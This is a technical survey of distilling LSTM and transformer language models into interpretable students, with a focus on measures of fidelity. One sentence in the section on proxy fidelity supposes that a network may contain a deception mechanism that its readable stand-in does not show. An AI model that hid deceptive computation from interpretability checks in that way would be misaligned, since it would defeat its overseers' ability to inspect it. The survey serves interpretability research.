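# Distilling recurrent and transformer language models into interpretable students: fidelity, lost context and accuracy

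## Teachers, students and how one is fitted to the other

In machine learning, distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves in nearly the same way. The complicated model is called the teacher and the simpler one the student, though papers also call the student a surrogate, a proxy or an extracted model. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. One is that a smaller model needs less computation to run. The other is that a student from a more transparent class of models, such as decision trees, lets people study a teacher that is too complicated to follow directly. Language networks are particularly difficult to study this way because the output at one word can depend on another word hundreds of places back, and simple models have few ways of keeping track of it.

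### What the teachers compute

A text classifier takes a whole text and outputs a probability for each of a few labels, such as spam and not spam. A next-word predictor, or language model, takes the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "Thanks for all the" assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other word in its vocabulary. Most current systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A student of a classifier has to reproduce only a handful of numbers per text, while a student of a next-word predictor may have to reproduce tens of thousands at every position.

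A recurrent network works through the text one word at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers $h_t$ that holds what it has computed from the first $t$ words, and at each word it computes a new hidden state from the old one:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W e_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is a vector that represents the current word, $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $U$, $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, which are the same at every step. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so $\hat{y}_t$ contains a probability for each possible next word. A classifier can use the same network but produce an output only at the end, from the last hidden state or the average of all hidden states.

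These equations don't limit how far back the context can reach, but in practice, Jurafsky and Martin write, the hidden state mostly reflects recent words. In their example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full," it is easy to predict "was" after "airline" but hard to predict "were", because the plural "flights" is far away and the singular "airline" is nearer. This happens partly because the error signal in training is multiplied once for each word it passes back through, and tends to shrink to zero.

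The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a second vector, $c_t$, for longer storage, and with gates that control it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each word, that multiplies another vector entry by entry:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old storage to keep, $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass to the hidden state. An entry of $c_t$ that records "plural subject" can last through the clause about the airline if its forget gate stays near 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), is a simpler design with two gates. Its reset gate can drop the previous hidden state,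 and its update gate sets how much of that state carries over. The same team could not get a meaningful result without any gating.

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, drop the word-by-word chain altogether. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built theirs on attention, which works as follows in a next-word predictor. From the vector at each position the network computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

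$$a_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A mask removes later positions, so the network cannot peek at the words it is supposed to predict. Several such attention heads run side by side (eight in the original) and the layers stack (six in the original). Since averaging ignores order, the network also adds a code for each word's position to its input.

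In a recurrent network, information from the first word reaches the five-hundredth through 499 updates of the hidden state, while a transformer can carry it there in a single attention step. The difference also matters for students, because a recurrent network compresses the whole past into one vector of fixed size, which is already something like the state of a simple machine. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text and no single place holds a summary.

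### Fitting the student

The basic procedure is the same for every kind of student. Researchers choose some inputs, run the teacher on them, record its outputs, and fit the student to that record.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, call the chosen inputs the transfer set. It can be the teacher's own training data or unlabelled text, because the teacher supplies the labels. The inputs can also be generated while the student is being fitted. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a network. An ordinary tree runs short of examples as it gets deeper, since each split divides the data again. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and gets the network's answer for each, so that it considers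 at least 1,000 cases before every split. These inputs may not look much like real ones, because TREPAN draws each feature separately. That is tolerable for a table of medical measurements, but drawing the words of a sentence this way would produce gibberish.

The record can hold just the teacher's top answer for each input, a hard label, or the full set of probabilities, known as soft targets. Hinton and colleagues argue that much of what a teacher has learned sits in the probabilities of the wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a chance many times larger than that of its being a carrot. Numbers that small barely affect the fitting, so they soften them with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$, the softened probability is

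$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a temperature of 3 turns the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Softening has limits. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that when a teacher is too accurate and confident, its soft targets start to resemble hard labels and distillation adds little.

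For the fitting itself, write $q^{(T)}$ for the student's softened probabilities, $y$ for the true label where there is one, and $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ for the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly the probabilities $b$ predict the distribution $a$. For a readable student $g$, chosen from a class of models $\mathcal{G}$, the objective is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \sum_{x} \Big[\, T^2 H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \alpha\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) \Big] + \lambda R(g)$$

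The two terms in the square brackets follow Hinton and colleagues. The first rewards the student for matching the teacher and the second for matching the true labels. They got their best results by giving the second a considerably lower weight. Softening shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ restores the balance. The last term penalizes complexity. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as a fidelity loss plus $\lambda R(g)$, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists tree depth and the number of rules among the things $R$ can measure. A large $\lambda$ produces a simple student that misses much of what the teacher does. Many methods replace the penalty with a hard limit on size, as Craven and Shavlik did with 15 internal nodes per tree.

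On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. When they removed every 3 from the transfer set, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against that digit. When they cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. They attribute this to high temperatures making the student match even the teacher's very low scores, which a small student does better to ignore. Readable students are usually smaller still, so moderate temperatures probably suit them too, but that is an extrapolation from experiments in which both teacher and student were neural networks.

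Many readable students cannot be trained with the whole formula, because standard tree-growing algorithms choose one split at a time and work from labels, and n-gram models are built by counting. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, redesigned the tree to avoid this problem. Each node sends an input left or right with a probability, which makes the tree smooth enough to train on soft targets by gradient descent.

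### Outputs alone, or hidden states as well

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, which is an advantage when the teacher is a commercial language model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) observes that most users of the leading models get text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, so they can only fit a student to outputs.

A student can also be built from the teacher's internal states. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran a recurrent network on many strings, collected its hidden state at every step, and clustered these vectors. Each cluster became a state of a finite automaton. For each state and input symbol, the automaton moves to the cluster that the network most often entered next.

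Boix-Adserà gives a theoretical reason to expect such access to help. Suppose a network has in effect learned a decision tree, and every partial path through that tree ("this feature is on and that one is off") is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Then, for inputs drawn uniformly from strings of bits, an algorithm can recover the tree in time polynomial in its size. The best earlier method, which only queried the network, needed time that grows faster than any polynomial. The first assumption does not always hold. Boix-Adserà states that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express, and access to the weights does not change that.

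Students that use the teacher's hidden states differ in whether they can run without the teacher. Wang and colleagues needed the hidden states to build their automaton, but the finished automaton runs on its own. Other students take internal variables, yes-or-no features read from the teacher's hidden states, as their inputs, so they work only while the teacher is running too.

### The families of student, and what makes one readable

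- A rule list is a series of if-then conditions in a fixed order, where the first condition that holds gives the answer.
- A decision tree sends the input through one test after another, each result leading to a new test or to an answer.
- A linear scorecard adds up points for the features present in the text and compares the total with a threshold.
- A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol.
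- A weighted finite automaton has weights on those moves, so that it outputs a score or a probability.
- An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences and sees only the last $n-1$ words.
- A short program computes the output in explicit steps of code.
- A sparse network is a neural network with so few connections left that a person can follow them.

These models are not interpretable simply because of their type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers use the word "interpretable" without defining it, and argued that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The meaning that suits students is Lipton's "simulatability", which requires that a person can trace a prediction by hand in reasonable time and that the model is small enough to inspect whole. *Interpretable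 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses much the same definition and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it.

A model can be easy to trace but too large to inspect in full. A tree 20 tests deep takes at most 20 steps to trace but can have over a million leaves. An n-gram model predicts by looking up counts, but the table of counts is too large to read through. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled one control policy into a single tree with 199 nodes, which a person could read through with patience, and into a random forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes. There is no agreed size above which a model is too large to inspect, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective.

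The student's parts also have to mean something to a reader. A soft decision tree has few nodes, but each one applies a weight to every pixel of the image, so a person sees a picture of the weights rather than a plain condition like "contains the word refund".

### Where the methods came from

Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks by the early 1990s, and Wang and colleagues trace the underlying question to a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky. TREPAN followed in the mid-1990s, with readability as its stated goal. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) instead wanted to shrink ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers that took too much storage and ran too slowly. Hinton and colleagues had similar aims in 2015, when they added the temperature and named the technique distillation. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton applied it to readable models again,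 training soft trees that outperformed trees trained on the labels alone.

### Explaining the teacher and replacing it

A student can explain a teacher that stays in use, or it can replace the teacher. Frosst and Hinton intended their tree to replace the network at test time, though the tree's decisions might be slightly worse.

A student meant to explain its teacher has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, since those are often what people most want explained, but a student meant to replace the teacher is better without them. In the objective above, the term weighted by $\alpha$ pulls the student towards the true label. This helps a replacement but harms an explanation, because it moves the student away from the teacher where the teacher errs. Wang and colleagues found that some of their automata classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. This makes the automata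 more useful as replacements, but they may mislead anyone who wants to learn how the networks handle long strings. Researchers therefore score fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, separately from accuracy, or agreement with the truth.

Vidal and Ferry cite Cynthia Rudin's objection that a student that only approximately explains its teacher adds another layer of opacity and possible error, since readers may see a rule the teacher does not follow. They also describe students that match the teacher on every possible input, but their main example compiles a forest of decision trees into a single tree, and even that search is computationally hard in general. A student that replaces the teacher avoids Rudin's objection, because people read the same model that makes the decisions. However, it must run without the teacher, so it cannot take the teacher's internal variables as input.

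## How fidelity is measured

A student can sometimes match its teacher on every possible input. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes an algorithm that turns a small neural network into a list of rules that gives exactly the same answers. In its example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The rule "ripe if red and either medium or big" agrees with the network on all six combinations of colour and size. The algorithm works forward through the network, writes each neuron as a list of conditions with a simple formula for each, and combines the lists. Combining $p$ neurons with $n$ conditions each can produce $n^p$ combinations. The paper gives a shortcut for this step, but the method still needs inputs with a few fixed categories, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 words.

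For language models, researchers usually estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs. Vidal and Ferry call this empirical fidelity, to distinguish it from exact equivalence. The estimate holds only for inputs like those in the sample, and fidelity often falls on out-of-distribution inputs. The estimate also depends on the measure, and which of two students is the better copy can change from one common measure to another.

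### Top-1 agreement

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same most likely output. If $t_j(x)$ and $s_j(x)$ are the probabilities that they give to answer $j$ on input $x$, then over $n$ test inputs

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j t_j(x_i) = \arg\max_j s_j(x_i)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This needs only the models' answers, so it works even when the teacher is behind a commercial interface. It ignores confidence, though. A teacher that is 51% sure of "spam" and a student that is 99% sure of it count as agreeing.

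A high $F$ can also be nearly worthless. If a spam filter labels 90% of messages "not spam", a student that always outputs "not spam" agrees with it 90% of the time. Agreement should therefore be reported with the majority-class baseline $F_0$, the share of inputs on which the teacher gives its most common answer. One way to combine the two is $(F - F_0)/(1 - F_0)$, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the student achieves. A student that agrees with this filter 92% of the time scores 0.2. In next-word prediction, the majority-class baseline is low because the teacher's top prediction varies widely across positions. A fairer baseline there is a table that lists the most common next word for each word.

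It also helps to split the agreement by whether the teacher is right. If the teacher's accuracy is $a$,

$$F = a\,F_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $F_{\text{right}}$ is the agreement on inputs that the teacher gets right and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ the agreement on its errors. On the first group, a student can agree just by being right, whether or not it learned anything from the teacher. An oracle that always gave the true label would agree with a 90% accurate teacher on 90% of inputs and would reproduce none of its mistakes. Agreement on the errors is more telling, because there the student has to be wrong in the same way. With thousands of possible answers this rarely happens by accident. With two labels, any mistake is the same mistake, so $F_{\text{wrong}}$ needs a control, such as a model of the same type and size fitted to the true labels.

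### What accuracy implies about agreement

The accuracies of teacher and student put limits on how much they can agree, but the limits are often far apart. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy and $b$ the student's on the same inputs, each of which has one correct answer. The teacher errs on a share $1-a$ and the student on $1-b$, so both are right on at least $1-(1-a)-(1-b) = a+b-1$ of the inputs, and there they must agree. For the upper limit, take $a > b$. The teacher is right on a share $a$ and the student on only $b$, so on at least $a-b$ of the inputs the teacher is right and the student is wrong, and there they must disagree. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed, which gives

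$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a-b|$$

Similar accuracy is no evidence that a student has copied its teacher. A 90% accurate teacher and an 85% accurate student can agree on anything from 75% of inputs, if they never err on the same input, to 95%, if the student makes all the teacher's mistakes and errs on another 5% of inputs. If there are two labels and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 78\%$.

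The same limits make raw agreement hard to compare between students. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy of it. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distil another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measure how often this student agrees with the original teacher. Only agreement beyond that level counts as fidelity. The control takes little compute for most readable students, and it also accounts for the majority-class problem, because the unrelated teacher's student learns the common answers too.

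### Comparing the probabilities

Top-1 agreement throws away most of what a next-word predictor outputs. Three other measures compare the whole distributions. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities at one position, $q$ for the student's, and $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ for their average:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

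$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The first measure, variational distance, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of words. Rare words hardly affect it. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes the distance about as much as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first change makes the word a hundred times more likely.

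Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it is sensitive to such changes. It equals the cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so a student that minimizes cross-entropy against the teacher's outputs also minimizes KL divergence. It is infinite if the student gives zero probability to any word to which the teacher gives nonzero probability. An n-gram model built from raw counts does this constantly, because it gives zero probability to any word that never followed the current context in the data. Smoothing, which moves a little probability to unseen words, makes the divergence finite, but the value then depends heavily on how much probability is moved. KL divergence is also asymmetric, and the reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is large when the student gives probability to words to which the teacher gives almost none.

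Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric, and it stays finite because $m$, the average of $p$ and $q$, is above zero wherever either of them is. It never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. Because of this limit, it does little to distinguish a bad student from a much worse one when both barely overlap with the teacher's distribution.

To see how these measures can disagree, take a teacher that gives three words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three possible students (natural logarithms throughout):

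| Student | Probabilities | Same top word | Variational distance | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | yes | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | yes | 0.10 | infinite | 0.038 |
| C | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | no | 0.16 | 0.058 | 0.015 |

A and B are equally far from the teacher by variational distance. KL and JS divergence both rank C above B, though C is the only student with the wrong top word. B is the worst choice for someone who wants to know whether the teacher might ever output the third word, and C is the worst for someone who only uses the top prediction.

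Researchers usually average these measures over many positions, which can hide what a simple student loses. If the prediction depends on a distant word at one position in fifty, a student that differs from the teacher at all of those positions and matches it everywhere else still has 98% agreement.

### Comparing scores

Some students predict a number, such as the teacher's log-odds, $\log P(\text{spam}) - \log P(\text{not spam})$. The usual measure is then

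$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are now the teacher's and student's scores and $\bar{t}$ is the teacher's average score. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a student that always outputs the average, and negative for anything worse. Papers also report $r^2$, the square of the ordinary correlation, which can be very different. It doesn't change if every student score is doubled or shifted by ten. It doesn't even change if every score has its sign flipped, so a student that gives the opposite answer to its teacher on every input can have an $r^2$ of 1. Its $R^2$, if the teacher's scores average zero, is −3.

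Both versions depend on how spread out the test inputs are. If half the messages are obvious spam and half are obviously not, the teacher's scores form two distant clumps, and a student gets a high value just by putting each message in the right clump. *Surrogate Fidelity* reports a real example, in which the log-odds of two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, on true-or-false questions had an $r^2$ of 0.66. Among questions with the same correct answer, the $r^2$ was only 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other.

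### Students that fail to match their teachers

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it has extra data and the capacity to copy the teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. On an easy task, classifying handwritten digits, the two small networks reached over 99% agreement. The teacher was trained on 200 digits, and distillation used up to several hundred thousand more images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network and a student with the same architecture stayed below 80% agreement, even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many variations reached 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with it nearly as much.

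They also tested LSTMs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. A single teacher was 79.4% accurate and its student was slightly more accurate, at 80.4%. They agreed on 86.5% of reviews, compared with about 68% if their errors had been independent. The student still differed from the teacher on more than one review in eight, even though both had the same design. With five LSTMs as the teacher, agreement rose to 90.8%.

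Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for why students fail to match their teachers. The first was that the distillation inputs were too few or of the wrong kind, so that students could match the teacher on them and still differ elsewhere. More varied inputs helped only slightly. The second was that training fails to find a matching student. This was the bigger problem, because students did not match the teacher even on the inputs used to fit them. In one experiment, agreement on those inputs was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With a quarter or less of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training got stuck in a poor solution. With 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Gradient descent therefore could not find a perfect copy of the teacher from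 an ordinary starting point, even though one existed.

That obstacle matters less for trees, automata and n-gram models, because researchers build most of them by choosing splits, clustering or counting. A more likely problem for them is that no model of the permitted size can behave like the teacher. But the same diagnosis still applies. If a student disagrees with its teacher on the inputs used to fit it, the cause is either the class of models or the fitting method, and more inputs of the same kind probably won't help. If it agrees on those inputs but disagrees on new ones, more or better-chosen inputs might fix it.

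### Does higher fidelity mean better performance?

Stanton and colleagues' most accurate students were often not their most faithful ones. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same mismatch in language models. They distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller models from the same families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. They measured how often teacher and student agreed on final answers, and how much the wording of their explanations overlapped, which they call reasoning fidelity. They scored this overlap with BLEU, a measure from machine translation.

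Neither agreement nor reasoning fidelity was a good guide to student performance. On six arithmetic benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, and only the two most negative values, −0.63 and −0.37, were statistically significant. On commonsense tasks it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none of the values were significant. For reasoning fidelity, the arithmetic correlations were between −0.25 and 0.01. "Performance" here seems to mean the gain from distillation rather than raw accuracy, since the paper reports that it shrinks as students get larger. That makes the negative values less surprising, because a student that starts out close to its teacher can have little left to gain. BLEU also compares what the models write, and a student can write out its teacher's steps without having used them to reach the answer.

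Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying the amount of data. They trained pairs of identical students on the same inputs, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on the true labels. On CIFAR-100, the distilled student was 25 percentage points more accurate than the other with about a tenth of the teacher's data, but only 2 points more accurate with all of it. They also measured how much more the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the other student did, and this extra fidelity correlated strongly with the extra accuracy. As they added data, the gap between agreement on the training inputs and agreement on new inputs shrank roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data, but both converged on a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. These fidelity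 results all come from image classifiers.

Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because both limits in the inequality above rise when a weak student improves towards its teacher's accuracy. Agreement therefore tends to rise whether or not the student has learned anything specific to that teacher. Comparing the student with its label-trained twin doesn't remove the effect, because the twin is less accurate. With the full data, the students are already close to the teacher's accuracy, so the limits barely move and fidelity and accuracy can vary independently. This would explain much of the difference between the two sets of findings. In any case, accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity directly.

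### Agreement about which words matter

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One might call a review negative because of the word "boring", and the other because the review is short. People read a student mostly to learn which inputs drive the teacher's decisions, so this needs a measure of its own. The usual way to get one is to delete part of the input and see how much the output changes. If $\ell(x)$ is a model's log-odds on a text $x$, the attribution of segment $i$ is

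$$\Delta\ell_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that segment. Attribution fidelity is then the $r^2$ between the two models' attributions over many texts and segments, while prediction fidelity is the $r^2$ between their log-odds on the full texts. Both need only output probabilities, so they work on teachers whose internals are secret.

*Surrogate Fidelity*, from researchers at Meta, applied these measures to eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question, and the researchers deleted every sentence in turn, 27,516 deletions in all. For models with public weights they also measured three kinds of mechanistic fidelity: whether the models attend to the same segments, whether a deletion changes their final internal vectors by a similar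 amount, and whether it moves those vectors similarly towards or away from the answer "true". The median $r^2$ values over pairs of models were:

| Measure | BoolQ, deleting sentences | BoolQ, deleting words | WinoGrande, deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 |
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 |
| Attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Size of internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 |
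| Direction of internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Models that agree on the answer often disagree about which parts of the text support it, especially at the level of single words. Repeating the sentence deletions gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Models with similar internal measures can also disagree about the supporting text. The models attend to nearly the same sentences, but one model's attention doesn't predict which sentences affect another's answer. Deleting a sentence shifts two models' internal vectors by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the answer. Two other benchmarks, with three and four possible answers, showed the same ordering.

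The comparison between prediction and attribution is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because of the two clumps described earlier. Median fidelity was 0.498 for prediction and 0.428 for attribution on questions whose correct answer is "true", and 0.407 and 0.429 on those whose answer is "false". On questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was much higher than prediction fidelity. So a lot of the apparent prediction fidelity was agreement about the correct answer. This weakens the claim that attribution is always harder to match, but it is another reason not to rely on prediction fidelity alone.

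Averages also hide the cases in which one model explains another well. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of passages where Qwen itself relied most heavily on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question and 29% for chance. On the other passages, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not distinguish the two groups.

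In all these experiments, one existing model stands in for another, and neither was fitted to the other's outputs. A student trained by distillation may do better, so the numbers do not estimate how faithful distilled students are. The same method can easily be applied to distilled students, and it is well suited to finding lost context. An n-gram student with $n=3$ uses only the last two words, so deleting any earlier word does not change its prediction. If the deletion changes the teacher's prediction, attribution fidelity drops, even on texts where both models choose the same next word. A drawback of deletion is that a text with a missing word may be unlike anything the teacher was trained on.

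### Same outputs, different computations

A student might match its teacher's outputs, and even its response to every deletion, but still compute them differently. One program can check whether brackets balance by keeping a count, and another by repeatedly crossing out adjacent pairs. Both give the same result on every string, so testing outputs cannot show which one a network resembles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. They note that if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a readable stand-in for a network, the network itself may still contain one. The same problem arises, they add, even if the stand-in reproduces the network's internal activations, since it may compute them differently.

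*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical framing in which an explanation is a simpler model that should correctly answer a chosen set of questions about the network. If the questions concern only outputs, several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and the proper result is the whole set of them, not just the one the method happened to find. There is also some direct evidence that a student can copy a teacher's outputs without copying its internals. When Lanzillotta and colleagues distilled GPT-style models on books, the students' internal features were often less similar to the teacher's than those of students trained on the text alone.

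To narrow the set of explanations, one has to intervene inside the teacher. Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions, which need a student with intermediate steps and a guess about which of the teacher's neurons correspond to each step. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$.
2. Run the teacher on $s$ and record the values of the neurons that supposedly carry some intermediate result, such as "the subject is plural".
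3. Run the teacher on $b$, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
4. Do the same in the student, replacing its intermediate result on $b$ with the one from $s$.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The score is the share of pairs on which the altered teacher and the altered student agree:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,T(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = S(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

The tomato network shows how a student with perfect output fidelity can fail. Someone who reads the rule might conclude that the network checks whether the tomato is red and whether it is big enough, then combines the two results. Suppose the base is a yellow medium tomato and the source is a red small one. In the rule, replacing the base's colour with the source's gives a red medium tomato, which is ripe. In the network, with the weights that Lal and Mithal give, each of the two hidden neurons outputs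 1 for a ripe tomato and 0 for any other. Neither of these tomatoes is ripe, so both neurons are 0 in both runs, and after their values are copied from the source run to the base run, the output stays "not ripe". Neither neuron represents colour alone, because each combines colour and size in a single sum.

The test cannot be run when the teacher's internals are secret. It also requires intermediate results to exchange, such as an automaton's states or a program's variables, and a linear scorecard has few. A failure may mean that the researchers picked the wrong neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that avoids this choice by estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first finding it, and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models. A pass applies only to the pairs tested. Barez and colleagues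 describe a case in which one team explained in 2023 how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

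## Rules, trees and linear models that copy text classifiers

A text classifier gives one answer per text, so its student can be as simple as a list of telltale phrases. The student's input matters most. Some students use only the text, for instance by checking whether it contains the word "refund". Others use internal variables that the teacher has computed from the whole text. Internal variables usually give much higher fidelity for the same number of inputs, but the student then depends on the teacher to represent what the words mean in context.

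### A ranked list of phrases

*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) turned LSTM classifiers into ranked lists of phrases of one to five words. In the list for Yelp reviews, "worst customer service ever" and "won't be back" mark a review as negative, and "hidden gem" marks it as positive. A program gives each review the label of the highest-ranked phrase that appears in it.

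To find the phrases, they split the LSTM's output into one factor per word. The network's score for class $i$ is $W_i h_T$, where $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$ is the last hidden state and $W_i$ holds the weights for that class. The storage vector $c$ starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of the changes at each word. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns this sum into a product:

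$$\exp(W_i h_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{i,j}, \qquad \beta_{i,j} = \exp\Big(W_i\big(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})\big)\Big)$$

A factor above 1 means word $j$ raised the score for class $i$, and a factor of 1 means it had no effect.

This split is exact, but it credits a word with whatever it changed at the time, even if a forget gate erased the change a moment later. Murdoch and Szlam therefore tried another split that counts only what is left at the end. Unrolling the LSTM's update rule gives

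$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

where $e_j$ is what remains of word $j$'s contribution after all the later forget gates. If the gate for some entry is 0.5 at each of the next three words, only an eighth of what the word stored there survives. The new factors use the same formula as before, with the running total $e_1 + \dots + e_j$ in place of $c_j$.

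To score a phrase, the method multiplies the factors of its words at each place the phrase occurs in the data. It then averages these products separately for the two classes and divides one average by the other. A phrase that multiplies the positive score by 3 on average and the negative score by 0.5 gets a score of 6 as a positive phrase. There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so the method considers only runs of consecutive words whose factors all exceed 1.1.

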